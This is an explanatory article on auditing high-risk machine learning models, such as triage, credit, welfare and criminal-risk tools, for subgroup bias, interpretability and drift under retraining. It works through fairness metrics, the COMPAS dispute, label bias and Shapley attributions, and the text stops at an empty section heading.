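# Auditing high-risk machine learning models for bias, interpretability and drift when they keep retraining

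## What an audit of a high-risk model is

Banks, hospitals and employers use machine learning models to estimate things about people that nobody can yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient in a waiting room needs urgent care, or whether an applicant would do well in a job. An audit of such a model is a documented examination against stated criteria by someone answerable for the verdict. The practice comes largely from bank supervision and from quality assurance in engineering, where the object being examined usually stays the same for a while. But the owners of many machine learning models refit them to new data, sometimes every night, so the version in use next month may differ from the one the auditor tested.

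### Scores, thresholds and errors

A model of this kind starts as a general formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer works through past cases with known outcomes and adjusts the parameters until the formula's outputs fit those outcomes closely. Developers then test the model on cases they held back from training, because a model can fit its training cases well and still do badly on new ones.

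For each new case, the trained model returns a risk score, usually a number between 0 and 1. To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which the hospital treats a patient as urgent or the bank refuses the loan. For example, a hypothetical emergency department has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom actually need urgent care.

| | Needed urgent care | Did not need it | Total |
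|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as urgent | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 810 (true negatives) | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the model flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. A nurse looking at a flagged patient wants to know the share of flagged patients who need urgent care, which is 80 of 170, or 47%. If the model's scores are calibrated, roughly 30% of the patients who score about 0.3 should turn out to need urgent care.

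Lowering the threshold catches more of the 100 but also raises more false alarms. Statistics alone can't settle how to trade one error against the other. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) works through a hypothetical tool that screens reports of child abuse. Its false positives overwhelm staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while its false negatives may leave a child injured or dead. The paper concludes that nobody can rank the two errors without stating the organisation's values. An auditor therefore needs the criteria in writing before they can learn much from the error counts.

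### What makes a model high-risk

A high-risk model is one whose errors can seriously harm a person's health, safety, livelihood or rights. Whether a model is high-risk depends on its use rather than its algorithm. Raji and colleagues point out that the same algorithm might identify cats or tumours.

European law takes a similar approach. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes high-risk uses as those that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. *Annex III* of the Act lists such uses, including software that filters job applications, systems that evaluate a person's creditworthiness (but not those that detect financial fraud) and triage systems for emergency patients. AI also counts as high-risk when it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. The rules for the listed uses will start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated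 products on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late.

Bank supervisors in the United States instead sort models by materiality. In the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, materiality depends on a model's purpose and how much of the bank's business depends on its output. The guidance uses "model risk" to mean adverse financial consequences. A scoring model for a small loan product could be immaterial by that test and still lead the bank to wrongly refuse credit to several thousand people, so a bank's list of important models is a poor guide to which ones are high-risk for borrowers.

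### How an audit differs from its neighbours

An audit ends in a judgement against criteria set beforehand. It can use evidence from both evaluation and monitoring. Developers routinely evaluate models by computing a table like the one above and keeping the better of two candidates, without having to issue a formal verdict. Monitoring repeats such measurements after deployment and raises an alert when a metric changes. Under the definition that Raji and colleagues take from the IEEE, an engineering standards body, an audit should also be independent and cover processes as well as products. International ISO standards reserve "audit" for processes and "evaluation" for products, but most writers on machine learning ignore that distinction.

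Conformity assessment is the legal procedure for demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under *Article 43* of the Act, either an outside "notified body" takes part or the provider relies on internal control, which *Annex VI* sets out. Providers of credit and hiring systems use internal control, so once the rules apply, these systems can lawfully reach the European market without any outsider having examined them. An inspection by a data protection authority is a different procedure. Galdon Clavell notes in *Checklist for AI Auditing*, written for the European Data Protection Board in 2023, that an authority may inspect to find evidence of an infringement, and only within the scope of data protection law.

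Her own idea of an audit is much wider. To pass, a system has to satisfy the auditor on its social impact, its proportionality, the involvement of users in its design and the means of redress for the people it affects. But she concedes that an audit starts from an existing system and does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist. Raji and colleagues are more hopeful, since their audits take place before launch and may lead the company to abandon the project. The disagreement is mostly about timing, because a lender that has already retrained a model twenty times can no longer decide against building it.

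### Who audits, and what they can see

Internal auditors work for the organisation that builds or uses the model. They can ask for training data, code and earlier versions, and to speak to the people who wrote them, but they share an interest with the team they audit, a limit that Raji and colleagues acknowledge. Commissioned auditors come from outside under contract and see only what the client allows. Independent auditors, often academics or journalists, may have no agreement with the company and have to work with what any customer could obtain. That can be enough to find serious problems, as when one external audit of commercial facial analysis systems found large differences in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

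*Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by who conducts them. The development team conducts first-party audits; another team, a related organisation or a customer conducts second-party audits; and an outsider conducts third-party audits. The paper uses a separate term, black box audit, for an audit by an outsider with no inside access, because an auditor can have either independence or access without the other.

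Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the levels of access more finely:

- With black-box access the auditor chooses inputs and observes outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, for instance the probabilities behind an answer.
- White-box access opens the whole model, including its parameters, and lets the auditor retrain it experimentally.
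- Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: training data, source code, documentation, details of deployment and the developer's own test results.

They argue against relying on outputs alone because nobody can try all possible inputs, so the result depends on which queries the auditor chooses. A system may pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the outputs for those cases. They wrote mainly with large proprietary systems in mind. A credit model with thirty inputs is easier to cover with queries, but the concern about developers who know the tests applies equally.

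*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as a minimum, because querying a system gives concrete evidence about that specific system, which documents do not. This is compatible with the case for broader access. Retraining is a further reason to want more than the minimum. Answers to queries are evidence about the version that gave them, while the data collection and the retraining code carry over from one version to the next, and auditors need outside-the-box access to examine them.

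### From bank validation to internal audits

Banks had to check their models long before the current interest in AI. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). It widened earlier advice that had concentrated on validation, the work of checking that a model performs as intended. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people who have a reason to find faults, the skill to find them and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Validators were generally supposed to have no part in developing or using the model and no stake in the result. They examined the model's design, monitored it in use and compared its forecasts with what happened.

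Much of the supervisors' guidance already dealt with models that change. They wanted banks to review each model at least once a year and validate every material change. When a bank adjusted a model, they recommended testing the original and adjusted versions side by side against real outcomes. If the adjusted version did no better, it was probably not ready to replace the original.

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies replaced SR 11-7 with guidance that they expect to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It excludes generative and agentic AI but still covers ordinary machine learning models for credit. The new guidance matters for retraining because the timing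 of validation now depends on the model's purpose, how often it changes and other practical constraints, rather than on a yearly minimum. The agencies also give more weight to the rigour of a review than to where the reviewers sit in the organisation. Validators test the model, while internal audit remains separate and generally checks whether the bank's whole system for managing models is rigorous and effective.

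In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a five-stage procedure for auditing AI products. Auditors settle the purpose and the ethical standards, map the people and systems involved, collect documents, run tests, and then weigh the results against the standards. The procedure borrows aerospace's method for listing the ways a design can fail and the medical device industry's design history file, which is a running record of decisions and changes. The tests show performance "at the time of the audit", in their words. The procedure doesn't specify how close two groups' results must be for a model to be acceptable, which an auditor has to know before giving any verdict on bias. The paper's examples are hypothetical, so they aren't evidence that such audits work.

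### A published procedure and its two pilots

Benbouzid and colleagues tried their procedure on two real systems. It has three phases and borrows from the auditing of information systems.

In planning, the auditor and the organisation map the system onto a common framework with four parts: its specification, data, model and deployment. They choose which parts to examine and take questions about risk from a European Commission checklist. During fieldwork, the auditor gathers what the developers disclose and checks it by experiment where access allows. Some tests compare the system with its specification. The auditor invents others to cover risks the developers never considered, but this may mean that two audits are no longer comparable. In the report, the auditor recommends remedies and specifies what should trigger the next audit, which may be a date or an event such as use in a new social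 setting.

In the first pilot, auditors examined a system, close to market, that recommends settings for a safety-relevant mechanical component. Engineers pick a setting from a ranked list. The auditors found that the interface did not show how uncertain the recommendations were. The system also did not log which settings the engineers picked, so nobody could tell whether they were simply taking the top of the list. The auditors proposed logging these choices and running trials with the list in shuffled order, to see whether engineers still chose the first item when a better one was lower down. They also asked for written thresholds of acceptable performance.

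The second system was the vision module of GARMI, a robot that assists elderly people. It is meant to analyse the patient's face during rehabilitation exercises and stop the session if it detects an expression of pain. The project team had done substantial ethical analysis but had not produced enough records about data and models for an audit of the whole system. The auditors could say what the team should document, and they asked it to demonstrate compliance with data protection law. They left questions of discrimination for a later round.

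These findings are useful for understanding records and working practice, but they provide very little information about how either model behaves. In the first pilot, the auditors could not obtain the actual data and all the models from development, some of which were no longer accessible, and in their summary they listed the model's training and validation as "not known". Neither pilot reports an error rate for any group of people. Benbouzid and colleagues reasonably conclude that some systems cannot be audited as they stand, and that auditors should check for this first. They also want auditing to start early and continue, because causes of failure become harder to trace later.

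### One version, one population

Even when an audit gets everything it needs, its verdict applies only to one version of a model, tested on one population over one period. Galdon Clavell recommends that the auditor record the version and its date, look for a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered the code, and check for a history of earlier versions with their training settings. These records establish which model was audited, but not whether the verdict still holds. The verdict can fail in two different ways.

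Changes in the world can make an unchanged model's flags less reliable. Suppose that in the emergency department above, only 50 patients in 1,000 now need urgent care, instead of 100, and that the model keeps its true positive rate of 80% and its false positive rate of 10%. It now flags 40 urgent patients and 95 others, so the share of flagged patients who need urgent care has dropped from 47% to 30%.

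The model can also change while the world stays the same. If the hospital retrains it, the new version could give exactly the same table on the original 1,000 patients but miss a different 20 of the urgent ones. It would then miss 20 patients whom the old version caught and catch the 20 whom the old version missed, so 40 urgent patients would get a different decision although every rate in the audit report is the same.

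Changes in the world and changes to the model tend to happen together, since the first are a common reason to retrain. Regulators have begun to respond. The EU requires a new assessment after certain modifications, and regulators elsewhere approve planned changes in advance. An auditor can separate the effects of the two kinds of change only by comparison. Running the old version on old and recent cases shows the effect of changes in the world. Running the old and new versions on the same recent cases, as the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended in 2011, shows the effect of the update. Both comparisons require a working copy of the old version.

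## Bias and how an audit measures it

The emergency department's model caught 80 of the 100 patients who needed urgent care, but that total can hide differences between groups. Suppose 80 of those 100 patients spoke the local language, and the model caught 70 of them but only 10 of the 20 who did not. Its true positive rate would be 88% for the first group and 50% for the second. To look for bias, an auditor makes a separate error table for each group and compares them. The difference between two groups in a stated measure is called a subgroup gap, which here is about 38 percentage points.

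A gap between groups is easy to compute, but an auditor can compare groups on many measures, and a model with no gap on one measure will usually have a gap on another.

### The measures and the complaints behind them

A hypothetical welfare agency uses a model to flag claims that probably contain a serious error, and it suspends payment on every flagged claim. For the audit, inspectors check all the claims by hand, so the auditor knows which ones had errors.

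| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Claims with an error | 600 | 360 |
| Flagged, with an error | 420 | 252 |
| Flagged, without an error | 280 | 168 |
| Share flagged | 58% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

Statistical parity means that the model flags the same share of each group. It addresses the complaint that one group gets the bad decision more often, whatever the reason. The model above fails it. An auditor can check statistical parity without knowing any outcomes, which helps when the outcomes are doubtful. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

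The impact ratio expresses the same comparison as a fraction. The auditor divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the rate of the group that does best. Here 42% of group A's claims and 65% of group B's keep their payments, so the ratio is 0.64. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning. The result depends heavily on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. If a bank refuses 4% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio of approvals is 0.98, well above the threshold, even though the bank refuses one group at twice the rate of the other.

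Auditors compare true positive rates to check whether the model more often misses people in one group who have the condition it is meant to detect. This matters most when a flag brings help, as in triage. They compare false positive rates to check whether people in one group are more often penalized for something they didn't do. In group A, nearly half of the people whose claims were correct lost their payments, compared with a fifth in group B. According to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, researchers in clinical prediction mostly check for equal true positive rates, alone or with equal false positive rates.

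Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome. If precision is lower for one group, its members can complain that the agency acts against them on weaker evidence. Calibration within groups applies the same idea to scores. A given score should correspond to the same outcome rate in each group.

Calibrated scores can still give unequal precision. Suppose the agency flags every claim scoring above 0.5. If most flagged claims score about 0.8 in group A and about 0.6 in group B, precision will be roughly 80% in group A and 60% in group B, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated.

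### Why the measures conflict

The welfare model has the same true positive rate and the same precision in both groups, yet its false positive rates are far apart. No amount of care by the developers could have prevented this. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p have the outcome. The model catches TPR × p × N of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. If precision (PPV, for positive predictive value) is 60%, every 60 correct flags come with 40 wrong ones. In general, each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is that number divided by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome. N cancels, which leaves the equation that Chouldechova uses:

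FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

When both groups have a precision of 0.6 and a true positive rate of 0.7, the last two factors multiply to 0.47 in each. The first factor is 1 in group A, where p is 0.5, and 0.43 in group B, where p is 0.3. The false positive rate must therefore be 0.47 in group A and 0.20 in group B.

An auditor who requires equal false positive rates has to accept a gap in another measure. Suppose the developers improved the model for group A until its false positive rate was also 20%, while its true positive rate stayed at 70%. Then 78% of group A's flags would be correct, compared with 60% of group B's, and group B could complain that its members were being flagged on weaker evidence.

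Statistical parity has the same problem. The share of a group that the model flags is TPR × p/PPV, so if TPR and PPV are equal across groups, that share rises in proportion to p. Even a model that never made a mistake would flag 50% of group A and 30% of group B. For calibration, Chouldechova cites a proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. If outcome rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, calibrated scores can't have equal averages across groups both among people who have the outcome and among people who don't.

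The conflict shrinks as the groups' outcome rates get closer. If p were 0.32 in one group and 0.30 in the other, the false positive rates would be 22% and 20%, a difference many auditors could accept. If p were the same in both, equal precision and equal true positive rates would make all the other rates in the table equal too. The auditor should therefore compare the groups' outcome rates first.

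### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. It does not use race as an input, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025). In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Its reporters then searched public records for new arrests within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted every score above 4 as high risk.

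| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, corrected data | 43% | 30% |
| Precision, corrected data | 55% | 49% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were more often labeled low-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, as the precision figures show, and that overall accuracy was also similar. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica's analysis, found that the scores were calibrated for both groups.

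According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), both sides were right because they were measuring different things. That is correct as arithmetic. Chouldechova showed that when two groups have outcome rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with equal precision for both must have unequal error rates. Closing the gap in false positive rates while keeping precision equal would require the true positive rate for Black defendants to fall from 72% to about 30%.

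But an unavoidable gap can still do harm, depending on how officials use the score. Suppose a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence. By Chouldechova's formula, the average extra penalty for Black defendants who don't reoffend is 12 months times the gap in false positive rates, or about 2.6 months. If a high score leads to support instead of punishment, the same gap favours them.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain the gap partly by criminal history, because more Black defendants had earlier arrests, which predict new ones. The false positive rate therefore depends on who is in the group as well as on how well the tool scores them, so a gap in that rate isn't proof of faulty scoring. But criminal history doesn't explain the whole gap. Chouldechova found that, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white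 ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced that to 1.7.

ProPublica's figures also show a gap between women and men that received little attention in the dispute. Of the women whom COMPAS rated high risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men, so the same label indicated a lower risk for women. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

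The last two rows of the table come from *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019). Barenstein noticed that ProPublica had left out recently scored defendants unless they had a new arrest, which put 998 too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this lowered precision by 8 to 10 points but did not change the false positive rates, because they depend only on people without a new arrest. By 2019, this was perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. An auditor who relies on precision or calibration should check how the sample was selected, since an error in the outcome rate affects both measures.

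In July 2016, before the argument was settled, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts.

### When the label is wrong

All of these measures except statistical parity and the impact ratio compare the model's output with a recorded outcome, the label. In the COMPAS data, the label is a new arrest, which stands in for a new crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people counted as false positives may well have reoffended. If police catch offenders from one group more readily than those from another, both sides' calculations may be misleading.

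Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that accuracy in predicting arrests is the wrong thing to protect when the arrest data are biased, and that a fairness constraint may even correct some of the distortion. This is a sound response to the common objection that making a model fairer reduces its accuracy, since it shows that lost accuracy does not automatically harm society. Showing that a constrained model predicts actual crime better is harder because, as they acknowledge, there are no reliable data on who commits crimes.

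A clearer example comes from health care, where Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial algorithm that selects patients for extra care. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the audit covered 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, 6,079 of them Black and 43,539 White. It also cites industry estimates that tools of this class are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm used health spending as a proxy for illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than they were. According to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*, fixing this would have raised the percentage of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

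*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so an audit that checked predictions only against the label would have missed the problem. In a made-up example of how this can happen, two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 who are seriously ill. In group C, all 200 have high spending. In group D, only 120 do, because the other 80 can't get appointments. The model flags 80% of high spenders and 10% of everyone else in both groups, so every error rate against the label is equal.

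In group C the model finds 160 of the 200 ill patients, or 80%. In group D it finds 96 of the 120 ill patients who are high spenders, also 80%. If it treats the other 80 ill patients in group D like any other low spenders, it flags 8 of them, so it finds 104 of all 200, or 52%. The audit reports a gap of zero when the real gap is 28 points. The auditor would also see that 20% of group C and 12% of group D had the outcome, and might reasonably conclude that group D was healthier.

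Equal error rates therefore show that the model reproduces the label equally well for both groups. The auditor needs other evidence, such as counts of chronic conditions, to check whether the label records need equally well for both. Obermeyer and colleagues had that evidence, and later developed a fairer version of the algorithm. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they also cautioned that they had studied one algorithm at one medical centre and that the results may not hold elsewhere.

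### Small groups and intersecting groups

Even with a good label, the auditor may not have enough people to measure a gap. A true positive rate uses only the people who had the outcome, so a large sample shrinks quickly. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate r among n people is 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n). For a hospital that tests its triage model on 10,000 patients, a tenth of whom need urgent care, and finds a true positive rate of 80% in every group, the margins look like this:

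| | Patients | Needed urgent care | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| A minority making up 10% | 1,000 | 100 | ±7.8 points |
| Women in that minority | 500 | 50 | ±11 points |
| Women over 75 in that minority | 100 | 10 | ±25 points |

The gap between two groups combines the uncertainty of both. For the gap between the minority and everyone else, the margin of error is 8.3 points, so a measured gap of 5 points could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 27,000 patients. In the example of the 20 patients who didn't speak the local language, the gap of 38 points has a margin of 23, so it is probably real but could be anything from about 15 to 60 points.

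The Broward County data show the same problem. ProPublica estimated how much each racial category raised a defendant's chance of a higher score, after allowing for other factors. The estimate for Native American defendants was almost three times as large as the one for Black defendants (1.39 against 0.48 on the log-odds scale), but its standard error was eleven times as large, so only the estimate for Black defendants was statistically significant. An auditor who looked only at significance would report bias against Black defendants but not against Native American defendants, who may have fared worse.

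Checking more groups creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If the model treated them all alike and the auditor tested each one at the usual 5% level, two would fail on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87% if the tests were independent. The auditor can name the most important combinations in advance or require stronger evidence from each test, but stronger evidence takes more people, and these groups have the fewest. For the smallest groups, the auditor may have to report that they can't tell whether the model is biased.

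### Sixty-three fairness metrics

Researchers have kept inventing fairness metrics. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) lists 63, drawn from 42 studies found in a search of the literature from 2014 to 2024. (The 2025 preprint, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, listed 62 from 41 studies.) Only 19 of the 63 were designed for health care, and only one measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do patients more good than harm. More than half depend on a decision threshold, which developers may have chosen without any clinical reason.

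According to the review, the choice of metric depends first on whether the labels, meaning the recorded outcomes, give a fair picture of the population. If they do, an auditor can compare error rates or calibration. If they may reflect unequal access to care, measures that ignore outcomes, such as statistical parity, are more appropriate. Of the 63 metrics, 48 take the recorded outcomes as given. The review also found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals with these metrics. Most assessments, it found, check age, sex and race separately, which would miss some disadvantages that an 80-year-old Black woman, for example, may face.

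Their advice on particular metrics is useful, but it is mostly expert judgement, since they ran no simulations and few of the metrics have been tested much on medical data. They advise against any single number that combines true and false positive rates, and prefer to report the two side by side. They recommend comparing the AUROC between groups, as long as the auditor also checks calibration. The AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random person with the outcome higher than a random person without it.

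Auditors who follow that recommendation can still reach different verdicts, depending on which of several reasonable calculations they choose. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, tested a heart disease model on about 166,000 patients. On a version of the measure that accounts for when a patient fell ill, the model ranked patients about equally well within each racial group, scoring 0.777 for Black patients, 0.776 for White and 0.769 for Asian. But hospitals apply one threshold to everybody, so comparisons between groups matter too. When the researchers included comparisons with patients outside the group, the scores became 0.765, 0.767 and 0.840, and the model seemed to work best for Asian patients. With a plain yes-or-no outcome, the scores were 0.790, 0.789 and 0.710, and the model seemed to work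 worst for Asian patients.

In practice, the more common failing is not measuring fairness at all. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* examined 45 prominent papers on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, and none evaluated a fairness metric.

### Can an auditor choose a measure without a moral judgment?

Technical grounds can narrow the choice of metric but can't settle it. Some metrics can reward a worse model over a better one, and others have no clear definition. But precision and the two error rates are all sound descriptions of a model, so the welfare agency still has to choose between them. If it chooses equal precision, nearly half of the innocent people in group A lose their payments. If it chooses equal false positive rates, it suspends people in group B on weaker evidence. As with the tool for screening child abuse reports, the data can't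 show which of these burdens is worse. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and I think the example supports her.

An auditor could prefer whatever does the least total harm, but would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. Chouldechova mentions estimates that wrongly labelling a future offender as low risk is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as the opposite mistake. If the ratio is r, minimising total harm means labelling everyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + r) as high risk. The threshold is 28% at a ratio of 2.6 and 6% at 15. Choosing the ratio is a moral judgment about liberty and safety, and adding up the harm also assumes that it doesn't matter which group bears it.

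A better reply is that legislators may already have chosen the measure. New York City, for instance, requires auditors of hiring tools to report impact ratios. An auditor can follow such a rule without relying on their own moral views, though the legislators had to rely on theirs to write it. Impact ratios also measure something narrower than people may think. Matos and colleagues note that meeting the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for complying with American disparate impact law, which concerns neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group.

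An audit has to end in a verdict, so the auditor can't just report every measure and leave the choice to the reader. Reporting them all is more informative than reporting one, but when outcome rates differ substantially between groups, some measure will nearly always show a gap. The developer will quote the measures that came out equal and critics will quote the others, as happened with COMPAS.

Matos and colleagues would replace parity with a minimum acceptable performance for every group. A practical advantage is that a developer can't pass by making the model worse for the group it serves best. If the emergency department required a true positive rate of at least 75% for every group, the model that caught 10 of 20 patients would fail, however well it did for the other groups. Somebody still has to choose the minimum and decide whether missed patients matter more than false alarms.

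Choosing a measure of bias requires a moral judgment, but an auditor can apply the measure without making one if someone answerable for the model has already made that judgment and written it down, with reasons. The written criterion has to name the measure, the groups, the label, the decision threshold and the largest acceptable gap. If the model keeps retraining, the criterion also has to be in place before each update, because a team that chooses its measure afterwards can usually find one on which the gap has shrunk.

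## Interpretability and what explanations can show an auditor

An error table can show that a model misses more people in one group than in another, but not which inputs produce the gap or whether the model relies on a pattern that will soon stop holding. To find that out, an auditor has to know how the model turns a person's details into a score. Some models are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, developers use a separate method to explain the model, and the auditor has to decide how much to trust the explanation.

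### Readable models and explained ones

A person can follow the whole calculation of a readable model. The most familiar kind is the scorecard, which adds up points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. Four facts, such as having at least two prior arrests or being 18 to 24 at release, add one point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A 22-year-old with exactly two prior arrests scores 2, for a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record scores 0, for a risk of 26.9%. A computer chose these points from data, although a person could have written them.

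Short decision trees and rule lists check a few conditions in order. Rudin gives a rule list that predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences, and predicts no arrest for everybody else. Additive models are a little harder to read. They have a separate curve for each input, and the score is the sum of the curves' heights, so an auditor can look at the curve for income and see where extra income stops improving the score. Any of these models can be too large to follow, such as a tree with 2,000 branches.

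A model is opaque when people can't follow it, either because it is too complicated, like a neural network with millions of parameters, or because its owner keeps it secret. According to Rudin, COMPAS, a tool for scoring defendants, is opaque because it is secret, and its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it. Giving an auditor full access therefore solves the problem of secrecy but not complexity.

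A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after the model is built. Some methods divide a model's score among its inputs. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Counterfactual explanations give a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. Surrogates are simple models trained to imitate the opaque one. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2026) reserves "interpretability" for how clear a model's inner workings are and "explainability" for methods that produce understandable accounts, but many writers use the two words interchangeably.

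### What auditors look for

Auditors want to find inputs that the model should not use. Anyone who reads Rudin's rule list can see that it uses sex, which might be unlawful in another setting. An opaque model may use an input that nobody meant to include. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that relied partly on the word "portable" printed on some images. The word identified the type of X-ray machine, so the model could become much less accurate in a hospital with different equipment.

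People who want to contest a decision need to know which recorded facts affected it, because one of them may be wrong. COMPAS uses more than 130 entries per defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one error, compared with 3% for a form with three. A defendant can check three facts in a minute and see whether correcting one would change the result.

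Explanations may also help an auditor predict failures. In a well-known case, a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This matched the data, because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Error rates on past cases would not have revealed the problem, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the risk score would probably have asked why.

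### A Shapley attribution worked through

Shapley attributions, which come from a method for dividing a team's winnings among its members, are among the most widely used post hoc explanations. Suppose a lender's model estimates the risk of default in percent. It scores a typical applicant at 10, the baseline, and one particular applicant at 30, and the auditor wants to divide the extra 20 points between her income and her debt. The score is 16 with her income and a typical debt, and 22 with her debt and a typical income.

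How much each input adds depends on which one the auditor enters first, so the method averages over both orders.

| | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 30 − 16 = 14 |
| Debt first | 30 − 22 = 8 | 22 − 10 = 12 |
| Average | 7 | 13 |

The method attributes 7 of the 20 points to income and 13 to debt. Low income alone adds 6 points, and high debt alone adds 12. The other 2 points appear only when low income and high debt occur together, and the method splits them equally between the two inputs.

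For n inputs, the attribution of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the score when the auditor enters only the inputs in the set S, and the sum runs over every set that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. A model with 30 inputs has more than 500 million such sets for each input, so SHAP, the usual software, generally relies on shortcuts or estimates. The result also depends on the baseline. If the auditor compared the applicant with approved borrowers, whose typical score might be 4, there would be 26 points to divide among the inputs instead of 20.

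An auditor could easily misread the 13 points for debt as the amount the applicant's score would fall if her debt were at the typical level. It would fall by 14 points, to 16. More importantly, the attribution describes how the model scores her, not what would make her more likely to repay. Her debt may be high because she lost months of wages to an illness. If a relative paid it off, her score would fall, but she might be no more likely to repay a new loan. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may make the same mistake by taking a correlation in the explanation for a cause.

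The attribution can't rule out discrimination either. If ethnicity isn't one of the model's inputs, the attribution will never assign it any points, even if the lender refuses customers from one ethnic group mainly because of their postcodes. The auditor still needs the group error tables to notice that.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

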